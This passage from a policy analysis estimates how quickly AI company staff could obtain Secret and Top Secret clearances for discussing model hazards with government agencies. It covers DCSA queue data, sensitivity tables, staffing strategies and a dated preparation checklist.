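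Real cases look more like the first group, with a few very long waits pulling up the average. At one intelligence agency in fiscal 2017, 80 percent of Top Secret cases finished within 315 days and 90 percent within 415. The Performance Accountability Council's figures show the same pattern in recent DCSA investigations, where the slowest tenth raise the high-risk average from 67 days to 82.

A lognormal curve, which rises quickly and has a long tail of slow cases, is a reasonable stand-in for the missing data. The share of cases decided by day *t* is Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*) ÷ *s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *m* is the median wait and *s* measures the spread of waits. The gap between 67 and 82 days implies an *s* of about 0.65 for investigations alone. The spread for whole cases is probably smaller, because a slow investigation is not always followed by a slow adjudication,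 so the base case uses 0.5.

With that spread, the Top Secret average of 243 days means a median of 214. About 4 percent of applicants would have a final decision by day 90 and 62 percent by day 250. For Secret, with an average of 197 days, the shares are 9 and 77 percent. Raising *s* to 0.65 barely changes the Top Secret share at day 250, from 62 to 64 percent, but nearly triples the share at day 90, from 4 to 11 percent. Because the day-90 share is so sensitive to *s*, nobody outside the government can say confidently how many people get a final Top Secret decision within three months.

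### Results at 30, 90 and 250 days

Of the 90 applicants, 63 have ordinary cases, which follow the curve, and 27 have complicated ones. The ranges in brackets come from varying the share of interim clearances from 36 to 80 percent, and the average wait from 160 to 250 days for Secret and from 200 to 300 days for Top Secret.

| | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, interim or final | 27 (16–36) | 55 (34–72) | 69 (59–77) |
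| Secret, final only | 0 | 6 | 57 (46–63) |
| Top Secret, interim or final | 11 (6–14) | 54 (33–72) | 65 (52–76) |
| Top Secret, final only | 0 | 3 | 44 (34–53) |

Fewer than a quarter of the 200 nominees would have final Top Secret eligibility after more than eight months, mainly because 110 of them never apply.

The "final only" rows are the right ones to use for planning work with nuclear weapons data and most intelligence, because an interim clearance seldom gives access to either. These rows are still optimistic for SCI because they leave out the wait for its separate approval. The first row applies to a biologist who has to read a Secret assessment.

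Refusals barely change the totals. At a refusal rate of 1 to 2 percent, DCSA would refuse one or two of the 90. An intelligence agency might refuse more, since denial rates at the ten agencies in the fiscal 2017 report ranged from zero to 5.9 percent. Few people would lose an interim clearance either. DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, made about 200,000 interim decisions in three years. It had withdrawn 143 interims among the contractor employees who lost their cases in 2017. That count excludes people whose cases were still in the backlog, but even if the total were several times higher, fewer than one person in a group of 54 would lose an interim.

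The range for the average wait is wide because GAO's audit makes an error of 20 percent plausible, which would put the Top Secret average anywhere from 194 to 292 days. GAO also found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

### What changes the result most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for Top Secret. The base values give 11 people on day 30, 54 on day 90 and 44 final decisions by day 250.

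| Input changed | Interim or final, day 30 | Interim or final, day 90 | Final, day 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens: 60% to 75% | 11 to 14 | 54 to 68 | 44 to 56 |
| Willing and ready: 50% to 90% | 7 to 13 | 36 to 65 | 30 to 53 |
| Interims granted: 36% to 80% | 6 to 14 | 34 to 72 | 44 |
| Complicated cases: 50% down to 15% | 8 to 13 | 39 to 66 | 37 to 50 |
| Average wait: 300 down to 200 days | 11 | 54 | 34 to 53 |
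| Nominees already cleared: none to 20 | 11 to 30 | 54 to 69 | 44 to 60 |

The number of staff cleared within 30 days depends far more on how many arrive with a clearance than on anything else. If 20 of the 200 nominees already have Top Secret eligibility that DCSA can transfer in a few days, the company has 30 cleared people instead of 11. This assumes that none of the 20 has an open vetting alert.

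The share of staff who get interim clearances has the largest effect on how many are cleared at 90 days. A company has some control over that share, since it can check forms for gaps and put forward people whose taxes are settled and who gave up cannabis long ago. It should not drop everyone with family abroad, because that could be illegal discrimination.

By day 250, the number of staff cleared depends most on how many are willing to apply, and nobody has published a figure for that. A company can measure willingness among its own staff in a week by describing the form, the travel reports and the years of monitoring, then asking who is still interested. Half might say no, so it is much better to ask in December, before promising an agency a team.

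### How 200 cases compare with the queue

The Performance Accountability Council counted over 152,000 open investigations in the spring of 2026. If all 200 nominees applied, they would add about 0.13 percent to that inventory, and the 90 who do apply would add 0.06 percent. In fiscal 2021, DCSA processed about 180,000 requests for contractors' investigations, or almost 500 a day, so the company's applications would have amounted to a few hours' intake.

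The batch of 90 looks larger when compared only with the most similar cases. According to NISPPAC, DCSA had about 7,900 Top Secret cases open for Defense Department contractors in February 2026, so 90 more would add just over 1 percent. About 17,700 Secret cases were open, so the same batch would add about half a percent. Neither increase would noticeably slow processing. The company's wait comes from the delay built into each case, so submitting fewer people would not shorten it.

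### A crisis in which thousands apply at once

Suppose an AI system has helped someone attack several power companies, and in one week the government asks DCSA to clear 5,000 outside experts for Top Secret. That number is only 3 percent of the inventory but more than half of the contractors' Top Secret cases that were open in February. If DCSA handled the experts as ordinary contractors, they would overload that part of the system.

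Queue sizes and average waits give a rough estimate of the delay. In a steady queue, the number of people waiting divided by the average wait in days equals the number who leave each day. With 3,000 Top Secret cases waiting for an adjudicator and an average adjudication of 126 days, about 24 leave each day. At the investigation stage, with 4,900 cases and an average of 97 days, about 50 leave each day. The two rates differ because the queues were changing and the figures come from different months. At those rates, 5,000 extra cases would take 100 to 200 days to process, so the last expert in line could wait three to seven months longer than usual.

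DCSA has much more capacity than that. It made about 722,800 adjudications of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and at that pace 5,000 would take less than three days. The experts' files would be more complicated than many of those cases. Still, moving adjudicators over from routine work for a few weeks would probably be enough to get through most of the surge, though it would delay recruits, shipbuilders and everyone else. Investigations would be harder to speed up, since they depend on former employers and neighbors answering questions.

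The interim clearance process would handle the demand best. DCSA had processed 62,000 requests by mid-April 2021, or at least 9,000 a month, and made interim decisions on nearly all of them within days. If it could still work at that rate, 5,000 applications would take little more than two weeks. If 60 percent were approved, about 3,000 experts could soon read ordinary Secret information about the attack, though few of them could see intelligence on who was behind it.

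### How many people a hazard discussion needs

Handling a single hazard probably takes about four people from the company: an evaluator who can judge the finding, an engineer who can change the model, someone from security, and an executive who can delay a release. A company preparing for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber hazards needs different evaluators for each, but the same engineers, security staff and executives can cover all four. Two evaluators for each hazard, four engineers, two security staff and two executives make 16. These numbers are a judgment about what the work requires, and a company with fewer models or customers could manage with ten.

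In the base case, an applicant has a 49 percent chance of a final Top Secret decision by day 250, so the company should start about 32 applications to get 16 decisions by then. That is two applicants for each post, which is about as many as the company could defend under the rule against excess requests.

A particular post can also stay empty even if the average number of clearances looks sufficient. If two applicants for a post each have a 49 percent chance of being cleared by day 250, the chance that at least one is cleared by then is 74 percent. A third applicant with the same chance raises that to 87 percent. If the company picks people with ordinary cases, who each have a 62 percent chance, two applicants are enough for 86 percent. These odds assume that the cases are independent, so they are too high when a shutdown or policy change delays everyone together.

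No public source gives the turnover rate of cleared AI staff, but if 15 percent leave each year, a group of 16 shrinks to 12 in two years and to 8 in four unless the company replaces them. Even if the company starts a replacement's application the day somebody resigns, the eight-month wait leaves one or two of the 16 posts empty at any time. Clearing 18 people would allow for this. Promotions also shrink the group, because an evaluator who moves to product work no longer has a need to know.

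### Three strategies

| | Cleared on the first day | Day 30 | Day 250 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 16 people in advance | 14 or 15 | 14 or 15 | 16, with steady replacement | The hazard may fall outside their expertise |
| Submit 200 nominees when the crisis begins | 0 | 27 for Secret or 11 for Top Secret, all interim | 57 final for Secret or 44 for Top Secret | Most arrive too late |
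| Rely on four cleared people to instruct the rest | 4 | 4 | 4 | Uncleared colleagues work without the reasons |

Clearing a group in advance is the only strategy that makes several cleared people available on the first day. It also takes the most effort in quiet years, and the group needs classified work to justify its access before anything goes wrong. A company might spend two years keeping eight evaluators cleared and then face a hazard that none of them understands, such as a model that helps people tamper with satellites. The government's planned reserve corps would have the same problem on a larger scale.

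A company that waits for a crisis before nominating staff knows exactly whom it needs, and officials are more willing to sponsor those people and grant them priority. Waiting can work for a slow problem, such as a year-long foreign campaign to steal model weights. It fails when a dangerous capability is found two weeks before a release, because nobody at the company is cleared to read the agency's answer.

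The third strategy gets the most out of each clearance. Four cleared people attend the briefing, the agency approves an unclassified instruction, and a hundred uncleared engineers carry it out. Uncleared staff can share information with officials much more freely than they can receive it. An uncleared specialist can usually explain the model to officials and give a cleared colleague questions to ask. The exception is nuclear weapon design, where the specialist's own work may be restricted.

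How much is lost this way depends on who remains uncleared. Suppose the company's best virologist is a Canadian citizen who noticed that a model corrects a common mistake in growing a virus. The agency replies, in a Secret document, that one of the model's five corrections works and the other four would ruin the culture. A cleared chemist reads it but may not realize that the working correction also applies to three related viruses, as the virologist would have, in which case nobody asks about them. The company then has to choose between blocking all five corrections, which frustrates vaccine researchers, and blocking only the one that works, which would reveal the classified part to every engineer who sees the filter. The agency has to approve whichever instruction the chemist passes on, and this could take days.

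A company with time to prepare should combine the first and third strategies. It needs a cleared group large enough to include an expert on each hazard, and a practiced way of turning what they learn into instructions for everyone else. If a crisis continues, it can add people through interim Secret clearances. Relying on only four people is tolerable for a small company, but it would stop working if two were on leave.

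### A dated checklist for a company starting now

This timetable assumes that the company already has a facility clearance and a government customer willing to support its requests. The target is 16 people with final Top Secret eligibility by September 2027. RAND, a policy research organization, divides vetting into up to six steps. The timetable follows a similar order: sponsorship, form, interim decision, investigation and final decision.

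| Date | What to do |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | List the hazards the company might have to discuss and the work each one needs. Count citizens from personnel records. Ask which staff have held a clearance in the past two years. |
| December 11 | Explain the process to possible candidates and let them decline without a reason. Tell those who accept, in writing, to stop using cannabis. |
| December 18 | Choose about 32 people, two for each post, and record the contract task that justifies each request. Ask the customer which cases need SCI or a Q, and whether it will request priority for both investigation and adjudication. |
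| By December 31 | Have candidates collect addresses, foreign contacts and tax records, and correct any late returns. Start transfers for anyone already cleared. |
| January 4, 2027 (day 0) | Open the requests. Check every form and set of fingerprints before sending them to DCSA. |
| February 3 (day 30) | Count the interims. About 10 of the 32 might have one for Secret, or 4 for Top Secret. Ask DCSA about any form it has not yet accepted. |
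| March | Hold an exercise with the customer in which a cleared employee turns a classified finding into an approved unclassified instruction. Agree on a room for SCI meetings, since contractors told NISPPAC that getting a new facility accredited takes 12 to 18 months. |
| April 4 (day 90) | Expect about 19 people with interims. If a post has nobody, put forward another candidate now. |
| July 20 | The average Secret case would end here. Ask the customer to raise any case that has not reached an adjudicator. |
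| September 11 (day 250) | Expect about 16 final Top Secret decisions. Have the customer nominate those who need SCI, and keep the slower cases going. |
| January 2028, then every six months | Compare the cleared group with the current list of hazards. Start a replacement for anyone who has left or changed jobs. |
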